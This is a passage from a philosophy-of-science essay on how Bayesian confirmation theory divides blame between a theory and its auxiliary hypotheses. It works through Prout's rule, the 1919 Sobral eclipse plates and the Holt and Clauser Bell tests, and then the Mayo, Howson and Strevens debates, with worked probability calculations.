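A chemist who understood this would not have treated T and A as independent, for the reason Strevens gives about auxiliaries already used in earlier tests. Suppose the chemist gives the rule a probability of 0.95 if the measurements are accurate, but only 0.5 if they are not. If the probability of A is 0.6, the prior probability of T is then 0.77 rather than 0.9. After the chlorine result, the probability of T falls to 0.63 if f is 2 and to 0.47 if f is 1, while the probability of A falls below 0.1 in both cases. The measurement still gets most of the blame, but the chemist no longer has much reason to rely on the rule.

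### From near-certainty to an illusion

The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860), recalled that almost all English chemists had accepted Prout's rule as absolute truth, partly because of Thomson's experiments. Chemists in Germany and France had not, because they trusted the Swedish analyst Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who found no simple relation between the weights. Berzelius thought the kindest response to Thomson's 1825 book was to forget it.

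*The Duhem Problem* argues that Howson and Urbach should have lowered the prior of T to allow for this scepticism. Howson and Urbach were describing Prout's followers, so a prior of 0.9 for T may be accurate, but then their verdict applies only to people who shared that confidence. A chemist in Berlin might instead give T a prior of 0.3 and A, the accuracy of the measurement, a prior of 0.9. Even with f at 2, the result lowers T to 0.08 and A only to 0.83, so this chemist blames T.

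In England too, Edward Turner concluded in 1833 that the rule was not exact, and so did Frederick Penny in 1839. But new measurements of carbon by Jean-Baptiste Dumas and Stas himself agreed with it. In the 1840s Charles Marignac of Geneva found that chlorine did not fit, and proposed that the unit might be half the weight of a hydrogen atom. Dumas later allowed quarters as well.

These changes made the rule easier to satisfy, so a match was weaker evidence for it. If weights fall at random, one in ten will lie within 0.05 of a whole number, but four in ten will lie that close to a multiple of a quarter. A match could therefore multiply the odds of the original rule by up to 10, but those of the new rule by at most 2.5.

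Stas had begun his research with almost complete confidence in Prout's rule. He varied his methods and measured the same element against several others. Silver's weight fit the rule when he calculated it from carbon's, but not when he used nitrogen's or chlorine's. By 1860 he had concluded that the rule, even with Dumas's changes, was "nothing but an illusion".

Physicists explained chlorine's atomic weight in the twentieth century. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different weights. One weighs close to 35 and the other close to 37, and the lighter is about three times as common. The modern atomic weight of 35.45 is about 35.2 times hydrogen's. So T was false, and A was false too, because the early measurement of 35.83 was off by more than 0.6. Prout correctly suspected the measurement, but he expected a better one to give 36.

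On Howson and Urbach's figures, this combination, with both hypotheses false, has a posterior probability of only 0.049. Someone can therefore follow Bayes's rule and still fail to blame everything that is at fault. Prout's followers did not necessarily reason badly, since someone who gives a theory a probability of 0.878 should expect to be wrong about one time in eight.

The calculation also included nothing like the true explanation, which is isotopes. Howson and Urbach treated a random scatter of weights as the only alternative to T, on the grounds that Prout's followers had done so. This avoids the problem Mayo raised about rivals nobody has thought of. But isotopes explain both why so many weights are nearly whole and why chlorine's is not, while a random scatter explains only the second fact. The near-whole weights therefore seemed stronger evidence for Prout's rule than they were.

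### Are the priors too subjective?

Howson and Urbach claimed that cases like Prout's show the Bayesian model to be "essentially correct". Mayo objects to this claim for the same reason she objects to Dorling's numbers, and adds that the model only turns Duhem's problem into the problem of justifying the probabilities. She cites John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesian methods. Earman thought these methods represent Duhem's problem in an illuminating way but do not solve it, and called the result a "highly qualified success".

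To press the point, Worrall imagines a creationist who has taken account of all the fossils and dating methods, has obeyed every rule of probability, and still gives creationism a probability of 0.999999. This is possible if the creationist started with an even higher prior. Worrall thinks any adequate account of evidence must imply that this belief is unreasonable, but a Bayesian who places no restrictions on priors cannot say that it is.

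Howson and Urbach accepted that they had no duty to regulate people's priors. They compared their theory to deductive logic, which determines what follows from a set of premises but not which premises to accept. Bayes's rule likewise takes the priors and likelihoods as given. On this view, the calculation for chlorine shows only that people with the stated beliefs should have kept Prout's rule.

Chalmers accepts Howson and Urbach's comparison of Bayes's rule to deductive logic, but he argues that we then learn very little about science from the fact that scientists obey the rule. He expects a theory of scientific method to explain how to judge an experiment, including the precautions the experimenters took and how they estimated their errors. Howson and Urbach say that their theory does not cover whether a person is right to accept the data.

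Mayo thinks that researchers should settle such questions by testing the auxiliary itself. She holds that weak evidence for A is a reason not to reject T, but does not by itself justify declaring A false. For chlorine, this would mean leaving the blame open in 1815, whereas a probability of 0.073 for A is a fairly confident verdict against the measurement, based almost entirely on confidence in T.

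The comparison with logic is a good defence of the calculation, but it supports less than Howson and Urbach claimed. Writing down the premises lets us see that the case depends on a factor of two, and ask whether someone who also had to explain boron could accept that factor. Logic helps in the same way when it exposes a premise that the speaker would not defend. But we can call Prout reasonable without qualification only if his premises were reasonable too, and the way he selected his data is a reason to doubt that they were.

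### What it takes for opinions to converge

Bayesians' second reply is that shared evidence gradually makes the starting points unimportant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* even uses what happens as evidence accumulates to test whether a logic of evidence is adequate.

Suppose T makes a result certain, and the result has a 1 in 10 chance if T is false. A believer starts with a probability of 0.9 for T and a doubter with 0.1. After one such result, their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.53. After three, both are above 0.99. Each result multiplies both people's odds by 10, so the believer's odds always remain 81 times the doubter's. This hardly matters once both probabilities are close to 1.

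The argument fails if either person starts at exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence can then change that person's mind. It also assumes that the two people roughly agree on how probable each result is if T is true and if T is false. Duhem's problem makes this agreement hard to guarantee, because the probability each person assigns to a result given T depends on how much that person trusts the auxiliaries.

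Two chemists might both give Prout's rule a probability of 0.9 and set f at 2, but differ on whether the measurement is accurate, with one giving that a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.9. When they learn that chlorine's measured atomic weight is 35.83, the first raises the probability of the rule to 0.92, and the second lowers it to 0.64. To agree about the rule again, they need evidence about the measurement.

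Repeating the same measurement may not add evidence against T, because a method with a constant bias will produce the same wrong figure every time, whether or not T is true. Results from separate methods with independent sources of error do accumulate. If each method is as doubtful as the first, and f stays at 2, each new failure multiplies the odds of T by 0.8, so it takes ten failures to bring the probability of T from 0.9 to just below one half. More reliable methods lower it much faster. If chemists give a measurement a 0.95 chance of being accurate, a single failure takes the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.47. This is why Stas's varied and careful measurements could discredit T when decades of rougher ones had not.

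Even where these conditions hold, the mathematical results guarantee only eventual agreement, with no limit on how long that takes. Worrall objects that this doesn't help with the creationist, whose belief is unreasonable now. Stas published 45 years after Prout, and some disagreement remained even then. Marignac replied to Stas that hydrogen could still be the building block of the other elements if a little mass disappears when its particles combine. Physicists later found that combining particles into a nucleus does reduce their total mass.

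## Experiments that contradict each other: the 1919 eclipse and the Bell tests

Stas's varied measurements discredited Prout's rule because they agreed with one another. When two experiments contradict each other, at least one must have gone wrong, whichever theory is true. Dorling applied his method to two such conflicts, one in a 1919 test of general relativity and the other between two later experiments on quantum theory.

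### Two telescopes at Sobral

General relativity implies that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars near the Sun seem to shift slightly away from it. Newton's law of gravity implies half as much bending, if light has mass. Stars that close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed an eclipse and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. They used two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil. The photographs from one supported Einstein's figure, and those from the other, slightly larger telescope supported Newton's.

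Let T be general relativity, and let A be the assumption that both telescopes worked as expected. In the cases of the Moon and of chlorine, a person could keep A by giving up T. Here A is false on either theory, so the question is which theory, together with a faulty telescope, better explains the pair of results:

new odds of T against Newton = old odds × P(results if T is true and A is false) / P(results if Newton is right and A is false).

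If Einstein was right, the larger telescope's result was wrong, which the astronomers could easily explain. The Sun's heat might have distorted its mirror, and large mirrors were more likely to distort than small ones. Distortion changes the focus and therefore the scale of the photograph. If the scale shrinks slightly, every star moves towards the middle of the picture, which cancels part of the outward shift and can make an Einsteinian result look Newtonian. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, notes that even a small change of focus can alter the scale by as much as the effect the astronomers were looking for. If Newton was right, something had made the smaller telescope show twice the true shift, and nobody could think of a likely cause.

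Dorling gives no figures for this case. Suppose that heat had a 1 in 20 chance of spoiling the larger telescope's result in this way, and that a fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doubling the shift in the smaller one. The two results together would raise the odds of T about fiftyfold. Someone who had given Einstein's theory a probability of 0.1 against Newton's would raise it to about 0.85.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is the weak point. A change of scale can enlarge a shift as well as reduce it, and Dorling acknowledges that nobody investigated whether the smaller mirror had distorted in the opposite direction. If the chance of that was 1 in 100, the odds rise only about fivefold, and the same doubter's probability reaches only 0.37.

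The astronomers did have some evidence at the time that the larger telescope was faulty, though. Mayo quotes a note that the Sobral observers wrote at 3 a.m. on 30 May, the night after the eclipse. They had developed four plates from the larger telescope and found "a serious change of focus", which they attributed to the Sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly. Dorling thought that there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time, and that support for it came only when someone re-examined the plates years later. He is right if "direct evidence" means evidence of the mirror's shape, because the observers saw the bad focus and only inferred the cause. Still, they suspected the telescope within hours, which makes it unlikely that they invented the fault to get rid of an unwelcome measurement.

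### Why noise hides a correlation

In a Bell test, physicists produce pairs of particles and measure both particles in each pair. According to local hidden-variable theories, each particle has properties that determine its results, and measuring one particle cannot instantly affect the other. The physicist John Bell proved that all such theories limit how strongly the two sets of results can be correlated. Quantum theory predicts correlations above that limit.

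Dorling considers two tests, by Richard Holt and John Clauser. In his account, Holt went first and did not find the extra correlation, and Clauser then found it with a slightly different apparatus. Dorling assumes that both men hoped to refute quantum theory and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. He chose these assumptions to make the case as paradoxical as possible and only suspected that they were close to the truth, so the example's arithmetic is more reliable than its history. The final probabilities would be the same if Clauser had gone first.

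Here T is quantum theory, with a prior of 0.45, and local hidden-variable theories have the other 0.55. A, with a prior of 0.8, is the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to detect the extra correlation. If T and A were both true, Holt would have seen the correlation. If either was false, he was certain not to see it, because there was no extra correlation or the apparatus was too insensitive to detect it.

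Clauser's apparatus has only a 0.5 chance of being good enough. His first results favour quantum theory, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the correlation is a random fluctuation. If T is true, the probability of this result is 0.505, which is 0.5 for the case where the apparatus works plus half of 0.01 for the case where it does not. If T is false, the probability is 0.01.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of Holt's result | Posterior after Holt | Likelihood of Clauser's result | Posterior after both |
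|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.09 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.505 | 0.892 |
| T false, A true | 0.44 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.01 | 0.086 |
| T false, A false | 0.11 | 1 | 0.172 | 0.01 | 0.022 |

Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory from 0.45 to 0.14. It also lowers the probability that his apparatus was sensitive enough from 0.8 to 0.69, even though he got the result he expected. An insensitive apparatus was certain to give that result, while a sensitive one would give it only if quantum theory was false. Dorling suggests that Holt did not publish because there was a 31 per cent chance that his apparatus was too insensitive.

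Clauser's result then raises the probability of quantum theory to 0.89 and trust in his apparatus from 0.5 to 0.94, because a faulty apparatus would have shown the correlation only one time in a hundred. Trust in Holt's apparatus falls to 0.09. (Dorling gives about 7 per cent, but his inputs yield 8.6 per cent.) Clauser's apparatus therefore ends up more trusted than Holt's, even though it was less trusted at the start and gave a tentative result that neither man wanted.

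This happens because noise affects the two kinds of result differently. Stray particles and imperfect detectors add unrelated events to the data, which weakens a correlation but seldom produces the pattern that quantum theory predicts. Someone who accepted quantum theory could therefore attribute Holt's result to an insensitive apparatus, which had a prior probability of 0.2, while someone who rejected it had to attribute Clauser's result to a 1 in 100 accident. Holt's experiment divided the odds of quantum theory by 5, and Clauser's multiplied them by about 50.

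The two results together would lower the probability of quantum theory only if the prior trust in Holt's apparatus exceeded 98 per cent. The calculation is much less sensitive to that trust than to the assumption that a bad apparatus rarely creates a correlation. Some faults are systematic rather than random. If a defect in Clauser's apparatus had a 1 in 5 chance of producing a false correlation, the final probability of quantum theory would be only 0.48.

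### Mayo's homework problem

Mayo calls Dorling's treatment of the Moon a homework problem. The student already knows that astronomers blamed the tides and has to find probabilities that lead to that verdict by Bayes's rule. Another student could swap the figures for T and A and get the opposite verdict. Finding suitable numbers therefore does not show which hypothesis deserved the blame.

Mayo also doubts that anyone can supply the probabilities Dorling needs. He needs to know how an astronomer would have bet on the size of the Moon's acceleration before anyone had discovered it, supposing Newton's theory was false. Mayo says she has no idea how to set such odds, and asks why they should matter to a scientist who already knows the result.

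To run the calculation in reverse, the second student must exchange the likelihoods as well as the priors. In the lunar case, exchanging only the priors leaves most of the blame on the assumption about the tides. The student must also claim that a false theory of gravity would explain the acceleration fifty times better than a disturbance of the Earth's rotation would. For Sobral, the student must claim that the smaller telescope was the more likely of the two to go wrong in the required direction. Other people can dispute these claims with evidence about gravity and mirrors, but Mayo is right that Bayes's rule does not check them.

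Mayo uses the physicist Oliver Lodge to show what can go wrong. Lodge was devoted to a Newtonian ether, a medium filling space, partly because he believed it let him communicate with his dead son Raymond. After 1919, he and others proposed that something other than the Sun's gravity had bent the starlight. According to Mayo, the Bayesian method would have entitled Lodge to be practically certain of some such factor merely because he was so sure of Newton.

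The example is less damaging than it looks, because Einstein's theory had predicted the amount of bending, whereas no rival to Newton's law had predicted the Moon's acceleration. Suppose that a Newtonian gave Newton's law a prior of 0.9 and gave Einstein's theory half of the remaining 0.1. Let the chance that no other factor was bending the light be 0.6, and the chance that an unknown factor would produce the right amount be 1/20. The eclipse result would then lower the probability of Newton's law to 0.36. But a Newtonian who started at 0.99 would still give the law a probability of 0.86, and would think it 87 per cent likely that some unidentified factor was bending the light. Bayes's rule does not forbid starting at 0.99 for Lodge's reasons.

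### Severe tests

Mayo wants scientists to test the auxiliary by itself, whatever they think of T. A hypothesis passes what she calls a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. This probability describes how often the test makes mistakes, not a degree of belief in the hypothesis. She calls her approach error statistics because it relies on such error rates.

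One of her examples shows why a good fit is not enough. Researchers expect a substance to cause lung cancer but find no more cancer among people exposed to it than among others. One researcher searches the records, discovers that the exposed people took more vitamins, and concludes that the vitamins offset the harm. This explanation fits the data, but anyone who looks at enough factors will probably find one that could have compensated, even if the substance is harmless. The explanation has therefore not passed a severe test.

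Mayo argues that physicists judged Lodge's proposal and its competitors by this standard for about three years after the eclipse. A. Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics replied that the effect would be negligible under the actual conditions, and that a large enough effect would need a serious drop in temperature, which the observers had not recorded. The critics could make this argument without knowing how likely Newton's theory was. Mayo compares them to a doctor who can test for a throat infection without listing every other possible cause of the patient's symptoms.

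By the same standard, astronomers had good reason to discard the plates from the larger telescope at Sobral. To use them, they had to know to within 0.03 mm how much the focus had changed between the eclipse photographs and the night ones, and they did not. Mayo points out that Newton's many defenders would hardly have let Eddington, who favoured Einstein, discard a result that supported Newton if they had seen any grounds to object.

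The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Mayo cites, says that scientists usually understand their instruments much better than the subject they are investigating, which is a reason to expect separate tests to work. In *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, Rowbottom (2010) draws on Karl Popper to make a related argument. He argues that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary has stood up to tests, and that this deals with Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian method does.

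### Evidence against A, and no evidence for it

Mayo distinguishes having grounds to think A is false from lacking grounds to think it is true. In the lunar case, astronomers had only weak evidence that the tides were negligible, and she thinks this is enough to explain why they did not reject Newton's theory. Before blaming A, she would require a severe test of the claim that tidal friction causes the acceleration. Dorling gives A a posterior of 0.003, which makes it almost certainly false, although nobody had yet done such a test.

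The two 20th-century cases differ in this respect. The bad focus at Sobral was positive evidence against one telescope. In the Bell example, nobody knows what is wrong with Holt's apparatus, and the only reason to distrust it so strongly is that Clauser's result disagrees.

The distinction is useful, but Mayo draws too strong a conclusion from it when she argues that an opinion about T should not affect the assessment of A because the two are independent. They are independent only before the result. Once the prediction has failed, any evidence for T is also evidence against A, as with the battery and the bulb. Adams and Le Verrier found Neptune by relying on T in this way, but Le Verrier's mistake about Vulcan shows that the inference can fail if T is false. A test of A that does not rely on T avoids this risk.

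### Howson's reply

Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, answers the complaint about priors by separating two cases. When Bayesians describe a historical episode, they cannot choose the priors freely, because the priors represent what the people involved believed. When the question is what people ought to believe, he accepts, as he and Urbach had before, that his theory does not restrict the priors. But observations never settle which theory is correct, so he thinks personal opinion is unavoidable and a method should show it openly.

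If Dorling described the astronomers correctly, the first part defends him against the charge of inventing numbers. It does not answer Mayo's main question, whether the astronomers were right to blame the tides. In *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997), Mayo says that if Howson told her his degree of belief in a hypothesis, she would want to know whether the belief was warranted.

Howson also attacked Mayo's alternative. He imagines a population in which 999 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test clears every healthy person, but also wrongly clears 5 per cent of the sick. The error rates are low, yet a person it clears has only a 2 per cent chance of being healthy, because so few people are healthy. He concluded that low error rates are no guide to whether a hypothesis is correct, and in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997) he called Mayo's rule unsound.

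Mayo reversed the example by supposing that 999 students in 1,000 from some group are not ready for college, and that an admissions test has the same error rates. If Mary, who belongs to this group, passes the test, Howson's method still gives a 98 per cent chance that she is not ready. If she came from a group in which half the students were ready, passing would give a 95 per cent chance that she was ready. Mayo objects that Mary had no chance to show she was ready, because students in the first group would be judged "not ready" whether they passed or failed.

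Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews this exchange and finds that Howson's charge fails. Mayo builds on the work of statisticians who never recommended their methods for a randomly chosen patient when the frequency of the disease is known, and who would also use Bayes's rule in that case. But Dethier thinks the story about Mary is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share Mayo's outlook. He also offers a reason to care about error rates. Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be almost sure that it lost, but many philosophers would deny that this person knows it, because they would believe the same thing if the ticket had won.

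Neither the disease example nor the Mary example settles how to divide blame between a theory (T) and its auxiliary assumptions (A). Howson's disease example works because someone has counted how many people have the disease. Nobody can count how often theories like Newton's turn out to be true, so the example does not support a prior of 0.9 for T. It is more relevant to A, since a laboratory can often measure how often a type of instrument fails.

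### Replacing a guess with a test

A Bayesian can accept much of Mayo's advice by using a separate test of A to improve its prior. Suppose someone checks Holt's apparatus on light with a known correlation before comparing his result with Clauser's. A sensitive apparatus always passes, and an insensitive one passes 1 time in 10. That 1 in 10 is both an error rate in Mayo's sense and the likelihood that a Bayesian needs.

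The check has nothing to do with quantum theory, but in this example its outcome strongly affects the theory's final probability. If the apparatus fails the check, Holt's result provides no evidence, and Clauser's raises the probability of quantum theory from 0.45 to 0.98. If the apparatus passes, the probability that it is sensitive rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the two experimental results together leave quantum theory at 0.50, compared with 0.89 without the check.

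The original guess about the apparatus still has some influence. A colleague who began with a probability of only 0.5 that Holt's apparatus was sound would raise it to 0.91 after the apparatus passed the test, and would end with quantum theory at 0.79. The two people now nearly agree about the apparatus, but the colleague still thinks a fault is almost four times as probable as the first person does, and Holt's result counts against quantum theory only to the extent that a fault is improbable. If the apparatus passed a second, independent test, the first person would put quantum theory at 0.09 and the colleague would put it at 0.29, so both would suspect that Clauser's correlation was an accident. A single, more severe test would have led them to the same conclusion.

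Mayo would not fully accept this translation. In her account, a hypothesis about one particular apparatus is either true or false, so it has no probability unless chance determined which. The check must also be independent of T. If the experimenters used quantum theory to calculate the "known" correlation, someone who doubted the theory would have reason to doubt the check.

Scientists also have to act before a decisive test is available, as astronomers did with the tides. Under Mayo's method, they would not assign blame until then. A Bayesian calculation can help them decide what to investigate first, even if it relies on guesses. Holt did not need to identify a fault in his apparatus to think that a 31 per cent chance of one was too high for him to publish.

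## Strevens's attempt to isolate the blame, and the objections

Dorling, and Howson and Urbach after him, asked how probable T and A are once a person has learned the result. Michael Strevens thought this question was too broad for Duhem's problem, which is how much probability T and A should each lose because they cannot both be true. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he pointed out that a result can also count for or against a theory in ways that have nothing to do with the prediction it contradicted, and that a posterior reflects all of these effects. Strevens looked for a formula that would isolate the loss due to the failed prediction, and his attempt started an argument with the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman that lasted until 2007.

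### Newstein's reputation

Strevens invented a scientist called Newstein, whose record links E to T for reasons unrelated to the failed prediction. As a numerical example, suppose that Newstein proposed the theory T and separately predicted E. Other scientists combined T with the auxiliary assumption A, which Newstein never endorsed, and concluded that E would not happen. T and A are independent, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. If T is true, Newstein is probably a good judge of such matters, so the probability of E is 0.8 if T is true and A is false. If T is false, the probability of E is 0.2, whether or not A is true.

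Then E happens. Although the prediction drawn from T and A has failed, the probability of T rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while that of A falls to 0.17. If the scientists had learned only that T and A were not both true, they would have lowered each to 0.33, because the priors were equal and that fact favours neither hypothesis. The rest of the change comes from Newstein's successful forecast.

Someone deciding whether to believe T should use the 0.67, and Strevens does not deny this. But the figure does not show how much the failed prediction counted against T, because it combines that loss with the boost from Newstein's reputation.

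Strevens also wanted a general rule for dividing blame, which full posteriors cannot supply. When a pair of hypotheses is refuted, the probability of either one can rise or fall, depending on the likelihoods. Bayesians could say that scientists are right to blame the auxiliary whenever the theory's posterior stays high and the auxiliary's does not, but Strevens thought this merely redescribed the problem.

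### The partial posterior

Suppose, then, that a person learns nothing except that T and A are not both true. Of the four combinations, only "both true" disappears. Its prior was P(T) × P(A|T), where P(A|T) is the probability of A on the supposition that T is true. The remaining three combinations have a total probability of 1 − P(A|T) × P(T). T is true in just one of them, the combination in which A is false, and the prior of that one was P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)). Dividing the second figure by the first gives what Strevens calls the partial posterior:

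Q(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) / (1 − P(A|T) × P(T)).

In odds, the formula is shorter:

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(not A|T).

The lamp calculation was an example of this, because every combination except the excluded one made a dark lamp certain.

T always loses probability, unless it was certain to begin with or was already incompatible with A. How much it loses depends on both priors. When P(A|T) is 0.6, a theory that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.78, keeping 87 per cent of its probability, while one that starts at 0.1 falls to 0.04, keeping only 43 per cent. T also loses more when A had strong support. If T starts at 0.9 and P(A|T) is 0.9 rather than 0.6, T falls to 0.47. If P(A|T) is 0.99, T falls to 0.08. Strevens adds that a successful prediction likewise raises the probability of T more when a person is surer of A.

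T and A play the same part in the derivation, so whatever it shows about T also holds for A. The less probable hypothesis therefore loses more probability, and each loss is exactly proportional to the prior probability that the hypothesis was false. With independent priors of 0.9 and 0.6, T loses 0.117 and A loses 0.470, a ratio of 1 to 4, the same as 0.1 to 0.4. Strevens admits that suspecting the less certain hypothesis sounds like a platitude, but he thought it worth deriving because Quine and others had made even this seem doubtful.

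The formula also avoids one of the hardest numbers to justify, the probability of a result if T is false. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in a complaint Mayo discusses, called this probability intractable because estimating it would require predicting "the future course of the history of science". Strevens's formula does not need it because, if T is false, T and A are certainly not both true, whatever theory turns out to be right.

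A person still needs a prior for T. Mayo notes that the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended fairly low priors for the hypotheses under discussion, to leave room for ones nobody has thought of. Dorling's prior of 0.9 for T leaves only 0.1 for all of these. If T starts at 0.5 instead, and P(A|T) is 0.6, its partial posterior is 0.29.

### Why the formula does not assume independence

Dorling treated T and A as independent. Strevens argues that they seldom stay independent once evidence comes in, because the theory's earlier tests have usually relied on the same auxiliary. He accepts that they might be independent before then. A theory of gravity and a list of planets, for example, are about quite different things.

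Suppose T has a probability of 0.96 if A is true and 0.81 if A is false, because A helped to produce some of the evidence for T. If the prior of A is 0.6, the overall prior of T is still 0.9. But P(A|T) is now 0.64, and the partial posterior of T is 0.76 instead of the 0.78 it would be with independence. The probability of A falls to 0.06 instead of 0.13. The probability that both are false is 0.18, about twice the 0.09 it would be with independence.

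Strevens's general claims require only that P(A|T) be high when A is credible and low when it is not, which is a weaker condition than independence. A failed prediction then counts more heavily against T when the auxiliary is well supported. Strevens argues that typical pairs of theory and auxiliary meet this condition, though the rules of probability don't require it.

When people already believe a theory firmly, the rules of probability keep P(A|T) close to P(A). If T has a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, P(A|T) must lie between 0.56 and 0.67, because the probability that A is true and T is false can be at most 0.1. The partial posterior of T must then lie between 0.75 and 0.80, however T and A depend on each other, while that of A could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If T instead starts at 0.3, P(A|T) could be anything from 0 to 1. Dependence therefore matters most for doubtful theories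 and for the auxiliaries of credible ones.

### Three answers from the same priors

People who learn a result learn more than that T and A are not both true. They learn which result occurred. The full posterior is the partial posterior multiplied by a correction:

posterior of T = Q(T) × P(E|T and not A) / P(E|not both).

P(E|not both) is the average likelihood of the result over the three surviving combinations, weighted by their priors. If T without A makes the result about as probable as this average, the correction is close to 1, and the partial posterior of T is close to the full one. Strevens thought this assumption reasonable in the cases that interested him. For instance, the irregularities in Uranus's orbit seemed to bear on Newton's theory only by showing that the theory and the accepted list of planets could not both be right.

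Dorling's astronomer and Howson and Urbach's chemist both started with probabilities of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, so their results can be compared directly with the partial posterior. Only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, so the table sets the likelihood for "only A true" at 1.

| Calculation | Likelihood, only T true | Likelihood, only A true | Likelihood, both false | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
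| Strevens, with independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| Howson and Urbach, chlorine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.878 | 0.073 |
| Dorling, the Moon | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |

Howson and Urbach's answer differs from Strevens's because of one entry, the factor of two that favours Prout's rule. That factor doubles the odds of T from 3.6 to 7.2, which reverses much of the fall in those odds caused by the refutation.

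Dorling's figures protect T in a different way. So few rivals to Newton's theory would produce the Moon's acceleration by themselves that the result almost eliminates the combination in which A is true and T is false. The odds of A are therefore about fifty times lower than in Strevens's calculation. T gains because that combination was the main way T could be false.

The posterior of T is between 0.78 and 0.90 in every row, but the partial posterior of A is badly wrong in the lunar case. It gives the assumption about the tides a chance of better than 1 in 8, while Dorling's full calculation gives it 3 in 1,000. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024), which compares the two approaches, concludes that Dorling's is preferable. The lunar figures support this conclusion for anyone who has defensible likelihoods, since leaving the likelihoods out discards the evidence that counted most against A.

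### A lottery with eleven tickets

Fitelson and Waterman made a similar complaint in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005). They argued that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks. If the result affects T and A only by showing that they are not both true, it must be equally likely under all three remaining combinations of their truth values. The hypothesis with the lower prior then always loses more probability, and two hypotheses with equal priors lose the same amount.

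A lottery example shows how easily this can fail. Eleven tickets, numbered 1 to 11, have equal chances of winning. T is the hypothesis that the winning ticket is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 11, and A is the hypothesis that it is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. Each covers six tickets, so each has a prior probability of 6/11, or about 0.545. The result E is that the winning ticket is 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9.

| Combination | Tickets at the start | Tickets left after E |
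|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 4, 5 | none |
| T true, A false | 1, 2, 3, 11 | 1, 2, 3 |
| T false, A true | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| T false, A false | 10 | none |

Seven tickets remain, three of which belong to T and four to A. So T falls from 0.545 to 0.43, while A rises from 0.545 to 0.57. The priors were equal, so they cannot explain the difference. If we had learned only that tickets 4 and 5 had lost, nine tickets would remain, with four for each hypothesis, and both probabilities would have been 0.44.

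The difference comes from tickets 10 and 11, which E also eliminates. Ticket 11 belonged to T alone, while ticket 10 belonged to neither hypothesis, so eliminating ticket 10 raises the probability of both a little. Strevens's distinction would treat the loss of these two tickets as extra information, separate from the refutation. But a scientist who observes E cannot learn the refutation without also learning that these tickets are gone.

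Strevens's formula works fairly well for T here, giving a partial posterior of 0.44 when the correct value is 0.43. The likelihood of E is 3/4 if only T is true and averages 7/9 across the surviving tickets, so the correction factor is 0.96. For A, the likelihood is 1 instead of 3/4, so the correction factor is 1.29, and the formula fails to show that A became more probable. Someone who checks the condition only for the theory can therefore get the theory's probability nearly right and still be wrong about which hypothesis to blame.

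### What counts as close

Strevens replied, also in 2005, that Fitelson and Waterman had mistaken his aim. He wanted to separate the effect of the refutation from the evidence's other effects, which one can do even when those effects are large. He also proved, using ratios, that the partial posterior approximates the full one under the condition he had given.

Ratios are necessary because two likelihoods can differ by a small amount even when one is many times the other. In Dorling's calculation, the likelihood of the Moon's acceleration is 0.001 if only A is true and about 0.044 on average across the surviving combinations. The difference is only 0.043, but the second figure is about 44 times the first. Dividing A's partial posterior of 0.130 by that factor gives its full posterior of 0.003. When the ratio is near 1, the correction is also near 1, so the partial posterior must be close to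 the full posterior when the two are compared as a ratio.

Fitelson and Waterman conceded this point in their 2007 rejoinder, *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem*, but argued that what Strevens's results show depends on how one measures the weight of evidence. Bayesians have proposed many measures, including the difference between the posterior and the prior, their ratio, and the change in the odds. The next table applies these three measures to the partial posterior, with P(A|T) fixed at 0.6.

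| Prior of T | Partial posterior | Probability lost | Share of prior kept | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.117 | 87% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 43% | 0.4 |

Strevens's claim that more credible theories lose less is correct if loss is measured by the share of the prior that survives. If it is measured by subtracting the posterior from the prior, the theory that started at 0.1 lost least, mainly because its prior was so small. On the odds scale, which Dorling preferred, all three theories lost equally, since their odds fell by the same factor.

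The choice of measure also affects what counts as a good approximation. For the Moon, Strevens's probability for T has to be multiplied by 1.15 to get Dorling's. This is a fairly small change in the probability, but it more than doubles the odds, from 3.6 to 8.74. Someone deciding whether to believe Newton's theory can ignore the difference, since both figures favour it, but it matters to an astronomer who expects further failures, each of which will multiply the odds again.

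The measures agree about a single refuted pair if all three surviving combinations make the result equally probable. The hypothesis with the lower prior then loses more by subtraction, by ratio and in odds. The formula for the partial posterior is a theorem, and nobody in the exchange denied it. The remaining disagreement is over how often real results come close enough to meeting the condition. In the lottery, chlorine and Moon examples, the condition fails for at least one member of the pair, which suggests checking the likelihoods before relying on the short formula.

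### When a rescue is respectable

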